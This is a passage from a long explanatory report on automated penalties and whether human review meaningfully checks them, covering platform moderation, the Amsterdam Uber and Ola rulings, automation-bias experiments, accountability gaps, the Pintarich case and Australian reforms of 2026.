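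Delay can be dangerous too. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Facebook, Instagram and Threads reported more than 2 million cases of child abuse photos and videos being shared in the last quarter of 2025. Leaving such images up until a moderator is free would let more people see and copy them. In the case before the Oversight Board, an Instagram user had posted pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. Meta acted on them only after she complained to employees she knew, and the board agreed that Meta was right to ban him permanently.

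Platforms also leave up a lot of content that breaks their rules. When users challenged a platform's refusal to remove content, Appeals Centre Europe found against the platform in 63% of the cases it could examine, compared with 52% when the platform had taken content down. Like the appeals against bans, these cases are not a random sample, but they show that leaving content up also harms people.

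These arguments are strongest for hiding dangerous material at once and weaker for permanently deleting a person's account, photographs and contacts, because a platform can hide the material and still have someone review the case before it deletes anything. Volume is less of an obstacle to reviewing account bans, since a company can review them without also reviewing every advertisement it blocks. Speed also lets a software fault cause more errors. Meta disclosed that a bug briefly more than doubled its false positives in late 2025.

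Even a quick correction can come too late. On 17 October 2026, Instagram's security software suspended the No Kings Coalition's account during the group's nationwide demonstrations in the United States, just over two weeks before the midterm elections. Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Says Claude AI Tool Triggered No Kings Instagram Suspension* (2026) reports Meta's explanation that a tool from Anthropic's Claude had been reading profiles and posts at about four times the normal rate, which looked like bot traffic. An automated review found the mistake about an hour later, and Meta apologised. The coalition had full access again at 5:33 that afternoon.

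## Does a human reviewer correct the system?

Amazon, Uber and Meta have all answered complaints about automated penalties by saying that people review the penalties. In the courier example, nobody reviewed the block. Suppose the company now makes a manager approve each one. Her screen shows the courier's name, a score of 57 and two buttons, "confirm" and "cancel". She can check that 57 is below 60, but the software has already done that. The screen doesn't show that he was waiting in a hospital with broken lifts, so unless she rings him, she will probably block him too.

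### What a reviewer needs

Meaningful human review requires information, time, competence and authority, and the manager lacks information. She needs evidence other than the score, such as a map of where the courier stood still and his own account of why. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* summarises official guidance from July 2025 that reviewers should consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm never received. The Dutch benefits officials were in a similar position to the manager, because they saw high risk scores without reasons. Bajgiran, a Harvard law student writing on the blog OnLabor, suggests that anyone reviewing an automated dismissal should ask whether the data is biased and whether the cause lay outside the worker's control.

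A competent reviewer knows what the score measures and how it goes wrong. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training that includes cases where the system is known to be wrong. Reviewers who train only on correct results get no practice at spotting errors.

A reviewer's authority to override a system may have little effect in practice. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much support they received. Advisers could change the category, but according to EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a paper from the EU's data protection supervisor, this power did not work well because they had too many cases, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override. Some local managers also discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities.

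Reviewers also need to be able to disagree with the system without suffering for it. If the courier company pays its manager a bonus for clearing 40 cases an hour, every call to a courier costs her money. EDPS points to Robodebt, where targets rewarded the number of debt notices and many employees processed them without proper review. Those employees could in theory have stopped a notice, but the targets discouraged them from doing so.

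Wagner et al. (2025) note that the choices on the screen also matter. If the only options are "confirm" and "cancel", the manager cannot delay the block to speak to the hospital first.

### Quasi-automation

*Liable, but Not in Control* (Wagner, 2019) uses the term "quasi-automation" for systems in which people act only as a rubber stamp and software does everything else. Its examples are drivers in self-driving cars, social media moderators, and police officers who search airline passengers picked out by software.

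In the police example, software combines passenger records with other data, such as social media posts, and estimates how likely each passenger is to belong to a group of criminals. Officers choose the threshold and decide whom to search. They are free to ignore a lead, but Wagner thought it highly unlikely that they would, partly because police forces use the searches to calibrate the system. He also cited the EU border agency's estimate that a guard at an ordinary border check has 12 seconds on average to decide whether a traveller is legitimate, and he doubted that guards would get much longer to assess an algorithm's output.

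A person's approval can change how the law classifies a decision without changing the decision. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that seriously affect someone. If the courier company's manager presses "confirm" every time, the same couriers lose their accounts, but the company can argue that a person made each decision and the restriction does not apply. The manager may also take the blame for those decisions.

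Wagner objected that most regulation treats a decision as either human or automated, so a process that combines the two can escape the rules for automated decisions. EDPS suggests that organisations address this by assuming a system is operating on its own where reviewers rely heavily on its recommendations, and designing their safeguards accordingly.

### Experiments on people who check automated advice

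*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 1999 aviation study of automation bias, in which people followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves and cross-checked less when the automation was present. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people in such settings both overlook problems that a system fails to flag and act on its incorrect advice. Someone reviewing penalties mainly risks acting on incorrect advice, because she sees only the people the software has flagged.

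Governments nevertheless came to rely on human oversight as a safeguard. Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School of Public Policy, examined 41 policies that required people to oversee government algorithms. He argued in 2022 that the policies assumed people could do this, despite evidence suggesting otherwise. He later told the Financial Times that overseers have tight schedules and many cases (Ford School, 2025). The EDPS also warns that organisations may test a system less thoroughly before using it if they expect reviewers to catch its mistakes.

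Expertise does not remove the bias. EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, radiologists at every level of experience became significantly less accurate. In a 2021 experiment, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described in short case notes. They chose less accurately when they received a wrong recommendation with a limited but easily understood explanation. Showing the courier company's manager a simple explanation for the score could therefore make her more likely to accept a mistake, and separate evidence about the courier's three weeks would help her more.

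The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels that an AI had suggested for data. They corrected fewer of the wrong labels when a correction took extra work, and people with a favourable view of AI also corrected fewer. An employer's reviewers are likely to confirm more penalties if they can confirm one with a single click but have to write a paragraph to cancel it.

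Recommendations can also change how much evidence people demand. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) measured this with signal detection theory, which separates two quantities that a simple count of errors mixes together. Sensitivity, d′, is how well someone tells real cases from false ones. The criterion, c, is how much evidence they want before they say yes. For a reviewer who penalises a share H of violators and a share F of innocent people:

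d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. Participants who saw no recommendation set a fairly strict criterion. Recommendations made participants more willing to say yes, but no better at telling cases apart than people who used a design built around hypotheses. Participants who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their knowledge did not affect the criterion.

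The earlier example of 2,930 flagged people, of whom 1,980 are innocent, shows how much a change in the criterion could matter. The reviewer's percentages are invented:

| | Violators penalised | Innocent people penalised | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict criterion | 80%, or 760 | 20%, or 396 | 1.68 | 0 |
| Looser criterion | 93%, or 884 | 42%, or 832 | 1.68 | −0.64 |

The reviewer is equally good at judging cases in both rows, but with the looser criterion she penalises more than twice as many innocent people.

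Other research gives some reason for optimism. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online participants with no stake in the task, or experts doing something unlike their normal work. When experts did tasks from their own jobs, researchers found much weaker evidence of the bias or none. The survey suggests that many participants in the other studies had no incentive to check carefully. That may also be true of some employees, particularly if their employer rewards speed.

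### When reviewers override

Human reviewers sometimes reject fair recommendations as well as unfair ones. In an experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI designed to be fair, and others from one that discriminated. The two groups were equally likely to follow the recommendations. EU Policy Lab (2024), part of the European Commission, reported that the professionals largely ignored the advice, so blind trust in the AI does not explain the result.

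According to EU Policy Lab (2025), the fair system reduced gender bias in the final decisions, but the professionals' own biases still influenced them. EDPS adds that participants tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A reviewer with this attitude may examine every case carefully and still leave an unfair penalty in place because it suits her employer.

Human reviewers can also override a system more often over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2018 study of Kentucky judges who adjusted their decisions to a risk tool's recommendations, then gradually returned to their earlier practice. This would have made their decisions worse only if the tool had been better than the judges.

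Reviewers clearly improved results in HMRC's Child Benefit pilot, where experienced staff caught mistaken matches by checking tax records as well as the flight data. Michigan's staff probably caught some mistaken fraud findings too. Human review may also help in bank lending. *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), from the German internet research institute HIIG, argues that staff are essential when an applicant's circumstances are too complicated for the model.

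### The Amsterdam rulings on Uber and Ola

Dutch judges had to decide whether Uber's reviewers did more than approve what software had found. Uber had told four drivers that it had closed their accounts for fraud and that the decision was final. The drivers sued in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters, with help from the campaign group Worker Info Exchange and the App Drivers and Couriers Union.

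At the first hearing, in 2021, Uber said it deactivated a driver only after two employees on its risk team had agreed, according to WageIndicator's *March 2021*. The court accepted that people had been involved, and the drivers appealed.

*Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, sets out the process Uber described on appeal. Software called ERAF looked for fraud using dozens of rules. Two members of the risk team in Kraków then made the final decision, and internal protocols required them to consider other facts as well as the software's findings.

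On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal issued three linked judgments, two on Uber and one on Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company. It overturned the earlier finding about human involvement for three of the four drivers. Uber had not shown that its employees' work was much more than "a purely symbolic act". The evidence had several gaps:

- Uber did not explain how its employees had influenced the decisions.
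- It did not make clear what qualifications or knowledge they had, as Worker Info Exchange's *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU* (2023) reports.
- The court saw no evidence that Uber had contacted these three drivers or let them give their side.
- There were no examples or figures for cases in which the risk team had spoken to a blocked driver and then made up its mind, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*.

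The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed that driver before closing the account, and the court found it sufficiently plausible that a person had really intervened. The court was deciding a data protection claim, so its ruling does not establish that Uber was right about the alleged fraud. An interview is a small burden compared with the loss of a driver's livelihood, and Uber might have won all four cases if it had interviewed every driver and recorded the interviews.

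The litigation covered more than deactivations. The drivers' lawyer, quoted by Worker Info Exchange, said the court had also treated ride assignment, price calculation, driver ratings and "fraud probability scores" as automated decisions. The court reasoned that the decisions made by Uber's pricing system seriously affected drivers because together they determined what drivers could earn, even if the price of a single ride may seem too small to matter. Ola had to disclose how it used fraud scores and profiles of drivers' earnings to allocate work.

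Both companies argued that explaining their systems would reveal trade secrets and help people evade fraud checks. The court found their complete refusal to explain disproportionate and ordered them to describe the factors they had considered and the general weight of each, in enough detail for a driver to understand the reasons.

Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, welcomed this but criticised the court for limiting the right to an explanation to fully automated decisions. Austria's data protection authority had taken a broader view in 2020, when it granted a request about a partly automated decision. Under the Dutch court's reading, a company can avoid both the restriction on automated decisions and the duty to explain its algorithm by showing that a person took part. This creates the incentive for quasi-automation that Wagner described, though the court reduced it by asking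 what the employees had actually done.

Uber did not fully comply. In October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court ordered it to pay two of the drivers €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay. According to the union ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, the only further information Uber had supplied was about the human review, and it had argued again that the decisions were not automated. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* reports that Uber said "very specific circumstances" had led it to flag the accounts and that human teams had reviewed the decisions.

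A separate complaint, brought on behalf of 171 French drivers, led to a much larger penalty. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million over deactivations between 2018 and 2022. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator that worked on the case, explains that the deactivations involved no human intervention. They included temporary blocks for suspected fraud and temporary or permanent blocks for low ratings.

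Uber disputes this and is appealing. It told Reuters it had never automated permanent deactivations and that only 126 drivers in Europe had lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021 (Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). The authority says Uber has since stopped the practice, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*. Uber also faces a collective action over automated pay and ride allocation, which covers drivers in seven countries since December 2020 (WIE International's summary of the claim, *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*).

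### How staffing limits review

The quality of review depends heavily on how many reviewers an organisation employs. Suppose the system in the earlier example flags 2,930 people every month, and a full-time reviewer works 160 hours a month:

| Time per case | Hours needed each month | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 49 | 0.3 |
| 5 minutes | 244 | 1.5 |
| 20 minutes | 977 | 6.1 |
| 1 hour | 2,930 | 18.3 |

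These figures leave out holidays, training and meetings. A reviewer can confirm in one minute that the name and score match, and in 20 minutes she may be able to read the file and ring the person.

If the organisation hires two reviewers, they have an average of about six and a half minutes per case. Whoever approved the budget set this limit before any case arrived, and may not have seen it as a decision about fairness. If the reviewers spend 20 minutes on each case, they will finish 960 cases a month and leave 1,970 waiting, so the backlog will reach 23,640 after a year. The organisation then has to hire more reviewers, delay the penalties, flag fewer people or tell the reviewers to hurry. It could also ask them to review only unusual cases, but all the other penalties would be unattended decisions.

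Under Robodebt, the department sent letters about 50 times as fast as its officers had previously reviewed files. If the same officers had still read every file, they would have had about 70 seconds for a case that used to take an hour.

Careful review is less of a burden than it may appear. If 20 minutes per case were enough to clear four-fifths of the 1,980 innocent people, reviewers would spare 1,584 of them a wrongful penalty each month, which works out to 37 minutes of work per person spared. Many penalties burden an innocent person far more than 37 minutes of work would, and so does an appeal.

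Giving reviewers more time may not be enough if reviewing is all they do. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that overseeing automation erodes the skills oversight requires, because people get less practice doing the work themselves. A manager who used to supervise couriers in person may know which hospitals have slow lifts, but someone who has only ever approved blocks on a screen would have to learn this from the couriers.

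### Records of whether review is real

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends measuring oversight by how people behave. The most obvious measure is the override rate, the share of the system's recommendations that reviewers reject. In the example, a perfect reviewer would cancel all 1,980 wrongful flags, an override rate of 68%, so a rate of 1% would be strong evidence of rubber-stamping. But an organisation usually does not know how many of its flags are wrong, and 1% could be the right rate for a very accurate system.

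A high override rate can be just as misleading. A reviewer who cancelled 1,980 of the 2,930 cases at random would match the perfect reviewer's 68%, but on average she would let off 642 violators and penalise 642 innocent people. If an employer set a target for overrides, reviewers could meet it by cancelling the cases that took the least effort.

The time spent on each case can show that a reviewer's workload was impossible. Someone who approved 300 dismissals in an hour had an average of 12 seconds for each. Averages can be misleading, though, because nine cases at one minute and one at 41 minutes average five minutes. Some cases also need only a moment, such as when the software has flagged the same person twice by mistake. Reviewers who know that their employer is timing them can leave a file open while they do something else.

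A better test is to add old cases with known correct outcomes to the queue, without telling the reviewers which they are. Their decisions would show whether they can tell innocent people from violators, which the override rate and the time spent cannot. The test works only if the old cases are as difficult as the new ones. Reviewers who catch an obvious clerical error may still fail to notice that a courier's delays all happened at one hospital.

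With records of contact with the accused person, the Amsterdam court could have answered one of its questions. Such records need to include what the person said and whether it affected the decision. In Deanna Amato's Robodebt case, the log could have accurately listed two telephone calls even though nobody had spoken to her.

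## Who answers for a penalty that nobody decided?

Suppose the courier who lost his account over the broken hospital lifts tries to find out who is responsible. The help-line worker can see his score of 57 but doesn't know how the software calculates it. The operations manager monitors average delivery times, and checking account blocks has never been part of her job. The analyst who set the pass mark at 60 had sensible reasons but has since left. Five weeks later the company restores the account and cites a clause in its terms that excludes liability for lost earnings.

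The courier has met four accountability gaps. They often come together, but each can occur alone.

| Gap | What is missing | Where it has occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Nobody can give the reasons for the decision | Dutch benefits officials received high risk scores for families without reasons |
| Checking | Nobody had the duty to check the decision | HMRC had no single senior official responsible for its Child Benefit exercise |
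| Blame | Nobody clearly did anything wrong | Instagram's security software mistook an AI tool's fast reading for bot traffic and suspended a protest group |
| Repair | Nobody has to put the harm right | An EU dispute body can find a suspension wrongful but cannot make the platform lift it |

Closing one gap can leave the others open. A platform that published its scoring formula would explain every block, but might still have nobody checking them. A fund that compensated people regardless of fault would repair the harm but not settle who was to blame.

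*The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* (Lechterman, 2021) sets two conditions for accountability. The parties need a basic agreement about who owes an account to whom, for what, and by what standard, and whoever owes the account must be able to give it. The help-line worker doesn't meet the second condition because she doesn't know the rule. The first may not be met either, if the company thinks it owes explanations to its investors but not to its couriers.

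Lechterman's example of such a disagreement is the World Bank, which researchers found highly accountable to the governments that authorise it and hardly at all to the people its decisions affect. A benefits agency can be in the same position if it reports its savings to ministers every month while a family whose payments it has stopped cannot reach anyone.

Lechterman also thinks people expect too much of accountability. It mainly serves to verify that someone has complied with a standard, and it cannot settle what the standard should be. An auditor could confirm that the courier company blocked only accounts below 60 for three weeks, but the audit would not show whether standing still is a fair reason to take away someone's work. Even so, he argues that having to give an account can expose and discourage serious wrongdoing before people agree on detailed rules, and can help them write those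 rules.

### Can anyone fairly take the blame?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias gave the best-known argument that sometimes nobody can, in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). In outline, it runs:

1. We can fairly blame people for what a machine does only if they could foresee and control its behaviour.
2. A learning machine goes on changing its behaviour through experience after its makers have finished with it.
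3. Its makers and operators therefore cannot fully foresee or control what it will do.
4. For some of the harm it causes, there is nobody we can fairly blame.

The argument does not apply to the courier's case, because a threshold does not learn. Anyone who knows the rule can work out in advance that three weeks of long waits will close an account, and the company can change the number whenever it likes. The company did not foresee this man or these lifts, but it did not need to in order to be at fault, just as a driver who speeds past a school is at fault without knowing which child might step into the road. Robodebt's errors were just as predictable, because its averaging was bound to give wrong answers for people with uneven earnings.

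Suppose instead that the company uses a model that retrains itself every month on customer complaints. The model begins to mark down couriers who deliver to hospitals, because patients complain about cold food. Nobody chose this pattern, and the staff may not find it for months. Matthias has a stronger case here, at least about this pattern.

The company could still foresee that the model would make mistakes. Testing would have given it an estimate of how many, and it chose to let blocks take effect before anyone reviewed them. Johannes Himmelreich disputes the premise about control in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019). He argues that a commander can have enough control over whether an autonomous weapon does harm to be responsible for that harm, even without directing each action. On that view, an operator who decides where a model runs and what it may do to people has control that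 matters morally. Daniel Tigard goes further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), arguing that our ways of assigning responsibility are flexible enough to cope with new technology.

Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *The Responsibilities of Agents*, break moral responsibility into parts that help to locate the disagreement. They use the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's example of a drunken captain whose ship is wrecked. The captain is responsible if the ship's safety was their job, their actions help to explain the wreck, and they had the necessary capacities, including access to the relevant facts. Matthias's argument depends on access to the facts. But the captain's job includes anticipating bad weather and obstacles, so ignorance is not always an excuse. A company that never examines a sample of its blocks lacks the facts because it has not looked for them.

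The excuse gets even weaker with time. An operator may have been unable to foresee a fault on the first day, but it can hardly claim that after a hundred couriers have described the same hospital. From then on, people can blame it for leaving the system running. Matthias's argument therefore seems right about a fairly small set of cases, in which a properly tested system does a new kind of harm before anyone has seen a sign of it.

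Even in those cases, somebody can be obliged to repair the harm. Lechterman reports that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum held people can be accountable for things they are not responsible for, such as what a subordinate, a pet or a machine has done. The owner of a dog that has never bitten anyone may not deserve blame for the first bite, but can still pay the doctor's bill. Lechterman also describes a proposal to treat the machine itself as accountable, because people can sanction it by modifying or deleting it. Deleting the courier company's software might protect other couriers, but it would not compensate this one for his five weeks.

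### Agency laundering

Some blame gaps exist because an organisation benefits from them. Rubel and colleagues call this "agency laundering", comparing it to mixing illegal cash into an honest business's takings. In their example, the head of a university department wants to abolish a subject and has the power to do it, but doesn't want to anger its teachers. The head appoints a committee whose members all want the subject gone, then tells the teachers who complain that the committee decided.

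Automated decision systems can take the committee's place. Applied to the courier company, the definition has five parts:

- The company is morally responsible for how it penalises couriers.
- It gives software a part in causing the penalties.
- It describes the software as neutral or reliable.
- This obscures the company's own part in the result.
- As a result, the company fails to give a proper account of penalties for which it is responsible.

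The last part matters most because it separates laundering from honest delegation. If the head of department had set up the committee out of a real commitment to democratic decisions, the head would owe the teachers an explanation only for setting it up. Likewise, a company can automate its decisions without laundering anything if it tells couriers that it chose the rule, why it did so, and who can change it.

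In one case that Rubel and colleagues discuss, ProPublica journalists found in 2017 that Facebook's advertising system offered "Jew hater" as a category of users to target, and suggested further categories to make the audience larger. Facebook explained that algorithms had created the categories from what users typed into their profiles. Its chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, said the company had "never intended or anticipated" such a use. Rubel and colleagues do not doubt this, but they add that Facebook had chosen to sell advertising while employing as few people as possible to monitor it.

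### Many hands and the nearest person

In 1996 Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in a computerised society, which Cooper and colleagues apply to machine learning in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022). The first is "many hands", where several people contribute to a harm and it is hard to say who is responsible. The second is that developers can dismiss errors as "bugs" that no software can avoid, and the third is that people can blame the computer as if it were a moral agent. The fourth is "ownership without liability", where software companies profit from a product but disclaim responsibility for it.

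Several people's decisions could easily have combined to block the courier's account. Suppose a supplier tuned the scoring software in suburbs where most customers live in houses, and the analyst tested a threshold of 60 during a quiet month. A product manager then made blocks automatic to clear a backlog, and a finance manager closed the couriers' telephone line. If any one of them had acted differently, the courier might have kept his account or recovered it within a day. Each can truthfully say that their decision alone would have done little harm.

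Someone can still be to blame for a penalty that nobody decided. Responsibility for Robodebt was spread across two departments and several years, but the public service inquiries still found individual officials at fault. Those inquiries followed a Royal Commission, however, and few people with a blocked account can expect an investigation on that scale.

It is easier to decide in advance who must answer for a penalty. Cooper and colleagues use the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliamentary committee or a regulator. The actor has to explain and justify what happened, and the forum can question the actor, pass judgement and sometimes impose a sanction. The actor can be someone who did not cause the harm but has the money to pay for it, the knowledge to explain it, or a senior enough position.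 If the courier company named one director to answer for every block, the courier would not have to work out what the analyst, the supplier and the two managers had each done.

Without such an arrangement, blame tends to fall on the person closest to the failure. Madeleine Clare Elish called this the "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article of that title. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argued that the human operator of a complex automated system can similarly absorb the moral and legal blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

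A manager may review a penalty by looking at a score and pressing one of two buttons. If a wrongly blocked courier sues, the records will show that the manager pressed "confirm", but they may not show that she had 12 seconds to decide or that her employer paid her per case cleared. Before blaming her, an investigator should ask whether she had any real chance to reach a different result. If she had none, whoever designed her job is at fault.

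### Vendors, secrecy and contracts

Many organisations buy their scoring software, which can widen all four gaps. The buyer may not know how the score works, and the supplier, who does, never deals with the person who loses a job or a benefit. The supplier may also refuse to disclose its methods, as Uber and Ola did when they told the Amsterdam court that an explanation would reveal trade secrets.

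In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a US school district had used scores from a private company's confidential statistical model to help decide which teachers to dismiss. Neither the teachers nor the district could check the calculations. A federal judge let the teachers proceed with their claim that this violated due process. He reasoned that the company could keep its secret, but that if dismissing people on secret scores was incompatible with due process, the remedy was to overturn the district's policy. This sensibly puts the burden on the employer, which chose the product and could have bought one it was able to explain.

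Contracts divide the cost of mistakes. In a hypothetical agreement, the supplier promises only "recommendations", leaves every decision to the courier company, and limits its liability to one year's fee of £50,000. A faulty update then leads to 500 couriers being wrongly blocked, and they lose £900 each, or £450,000 in total. The supplier pays at most £50,000 of this. If the couriers can recover their losses from the courier company, it bears at least £400,000. If the company's own terms exclude liability for lost earnings and those terms are enforceable, the couriers bear the loss.

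An agreement between two companies does not normally cancel what either owes to a third person, but it does affect how carefully each behaves. A supplier that risks only £50,000 has less reason to test an update thoroughly, and the courier company cannot test a system it cannot inspect. A buyer could ask for access to the model, records of each decision, and a higher limit on the supplier's liability before it signs, when it has the most bargaining power.

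### A letter that was not a decision

A person who wants to legally challenge a penalty usually has to point to a decision. An Australian court considered what counts as a decision in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). The case concerned a letter in the taxpayer's favour, not a penalty imposed by software, but the court's reasoning affects such penalties too.

Joseph Pintarich had filed several years of tax returns late. In November 2014 he owed A$1,156,787.72, about A$821,000 in tax and A$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the tax office to cancel all the interest. An officer in Hobart, Mr Celantano, discussed the request with both men and noted that Pintarich should pay the tax in full while the office considered the interest.

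On 8 December the tax office sent Pintarich a letter agreeing to accept a lump sum of A$839,115.43 by 30 January. The letter described this as a "payout figure" that included interest. Celantano had typed information into one of hundreds of computer templates, and the system had produced and posted the letter. He had not read the letter and could not explain how the sentence about interest had got into it.

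Pintarich relied on the letter, borrowed the money from his bank and paid on time. The tax office later told him that it had sent the letter by mistake. In May 2016 it cancelled only a small part of the interest and demanded about A$361,000 within 14 days, as *'It is a bad look'* recounts. Pintarich argued that the office had already cancelled the interest in 2014 and had no power to decide again.

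Two of the three judges, Moshinsky and Derrington, ruled against Pintarich. They agreed with him that the natural reading of the letter was that the lump sum would settle everything. But they held that a decision to cancel interest needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. Celantano had never reached a conclusion about the interest, so there had been no decision. The judges acknowledged that the outcome might seem unfair. HWL Ebsworth's *Automated decision making and administrative law* (2021) quotes their description of the circumstances as "quite unusual".

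Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the expectation that a human mind lies behind each decision might be "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", because departments already relied on automated systems for bulk decisions. He would have asked whether the conduct fell within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand it as a decision. Celantano had the authority to cancel the interest and was doing his job. Kerr saw no difference between this case and that of an officer who dictates a letter, gets it back with a mistake, and signs it without checking.

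He also objected that the tax office was treating one part of the letter, the payment arrangement, as its decision but not another part. He doubted that such cases would stay rare as officials came to depend more on automation. His approach seems fairer, since Celantano could have read the letter, but Pintarich could not have known what Celantano was thinking. Legalwise Seminars' *Automated ATO 'decision' letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails* reports that an attempt to take the case to the High Court failed, and warns that the tax office could use the same argument against other people who rely on automated letters.

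The *Pintarich* ruling could both help and hinder people who challenge automated penalties. Suppose a computer sends a woman a debt notice for A$5,000 that no official has considered. She could argue that she owes nothing, because nobody decided that she did. But the main federal statute for challenging official decisions applies only if there is a "decision", so a court might also have nothing to review. AUSPUBLAW's *The Rise of Automated Decision-Making in the Administrative State* (2021) concludes that *Pintarich* casts doubt on whether people can challenge automated decisions under that statute. They can still try other legal routes, including one in the constitution.

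The doubt may not last. The majority's case involved an officer who had meant to send a different message, so they did not have to consider a system designed to decide cases alone. The academic article *Deliberation and automation* argues for a flexible, modern reading of "decision". LSJ, a lawyers' journal, lists an Administrative and Judicial Review Legislation Amendment Bill among the developments of 2026, so parliament may change the statute.

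### Laws that treat a computer's output as an official's decision

Parliament can avoid the problem by deeming, which means telling courts to treat one thing as if it were another. Kerr gave the example of section 66 of Australia's Business Names Registration Act 2011, which lets a computer program make decisions that count as the agency's own. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) advises that a system needs express legislative authority to make an administrative decision under legislation.

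A deeming provision gives the woman with the A$5,000 notice a decision to challenge and an agency that must defend it. But it doesn't ensure that anyone has checked the debt or can explain it. It also gives wrong results the same legal force as right ones until somebody challenges them, which helps the agency more than the people who never open the letter.

Deeming is also safer for decisions that need only calculation, such as whether a form arrived within 28 days, than for those that need judgement, such as whether someone had a good reason for sending it late. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Automated decision making* (2025) explains that Senate committees check whether a bill would let software make discretionary decisions, or apply fixed criteria inflexibly where each case should be considered on its merits. The courier's rule would fail that test if blocking an account were supposed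 to depend on whether the man had behaved badly.

### Australian reform in 2026

In 2023, the Robodebt Royal Commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions. The government consulted the public from November 2024 to January 2025, and in August 2025 the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* said the framework was still under consideration. In 2026, the government gave the Attorney-General the task of developing it, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. That September, The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reported that the government had still not committed to safeguards.

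From November 2025, assessors of older people's care needs in Australia had to enter their findings into a tool that set each person's level of funding, and they could not override it. The tool lowered the funding level of some people who had asked for a new assessment because their health had worsened. The health department received 834 requests for internal review, iTnews reported, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman began an investigation. The funding decisions were not disciplinary, but the assessors were in a moral crumple zone because they met the families and could not correct the result.

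The Senate passed a bill to make the tool support assessors' judgement rather than replace it. The government then conceded a narrower change, covering only "clearly incorrect" results, according to *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), a statement by Kate Chaney, an independent MP who wants a general law.

In August 2026, Australia's Parliament passed a bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), as Weisenberger reported in *Robodebt encore?* (2026). The bill allows automated decisions, with what the Parliament of Australia's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) calls protections and requirements on how the agency automates them. The memorandum puts the number of claims at about 660,000 a day, too many for staff to verify each one before paying.

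The bill also lets computers make "evaluative determinations", which include exercising a discretion and forming "a state of mind". This looks like a direct answer to *Pintarich*, since parliament would be authorising a computer to supply any mental process the law requires. Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner, wrote in a LinkedIn post quoted by iTnews that the change would make automated NDIS decisions harder to review. The Human Technology Institute (2026), which he helps to run, had warned the Senate that the agency's chief executive would be able to automate many types of decision.

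The same bill gives people more protection against debts than Robodebt's recipients had. People in the scheme must keep certain records for three years, and a missing record can create a debt. *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026), from the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, summarises amendments that require the agency to tell people that a debt exists and why, give them 28 days to respond, and then explain how and why it decided to recover the money. People who lack the required record can offer other evidence, and the agency can waive debts under A$500 that would cost too much to collect.

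Chaney introduced her own bill on 7 September. It would require agencies to disclose where they use automated decisions, let a person override high-risk ones, and provide a fast review. She reports that nearly 80% of the people she surveyed wanted mandatory rules, but her consultation drew mainly on her constituents and may not reflect the whole country.

Australians often cannot tell whether a computer decided their case. The country's information regulator examined the websites of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions and found that only four disclosed doing so, iTnews reported. None had published a policy on how it used the technology. From 10 December 2026, privacy law will require an organisation's privacy policy to say if software makes decisions with serious effects on people, or plays a large part in them, according to the legal news site Mondaq. Two committees of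 lawyers also want organisations to alert the affected person promptly and explain whether the decision is open to review, and by when, LSJ reports. Someone who has just received a debt notice is more likely to read such an alert than a privacy policy.

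## What does the law require before a machine may punish?

Some laws prohibit an automated penalty until a person has decided on it. Others let software impose the penalty first and give the penalised person a right to human review afterwards, as the EU's Digital Services Act does for online accounts. The difference matters most to people who live on each week's earnings, such as couriers, who can keep working during a dispute only if the review happens before their account is blocked.

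### The EU's general rule and its exceptions

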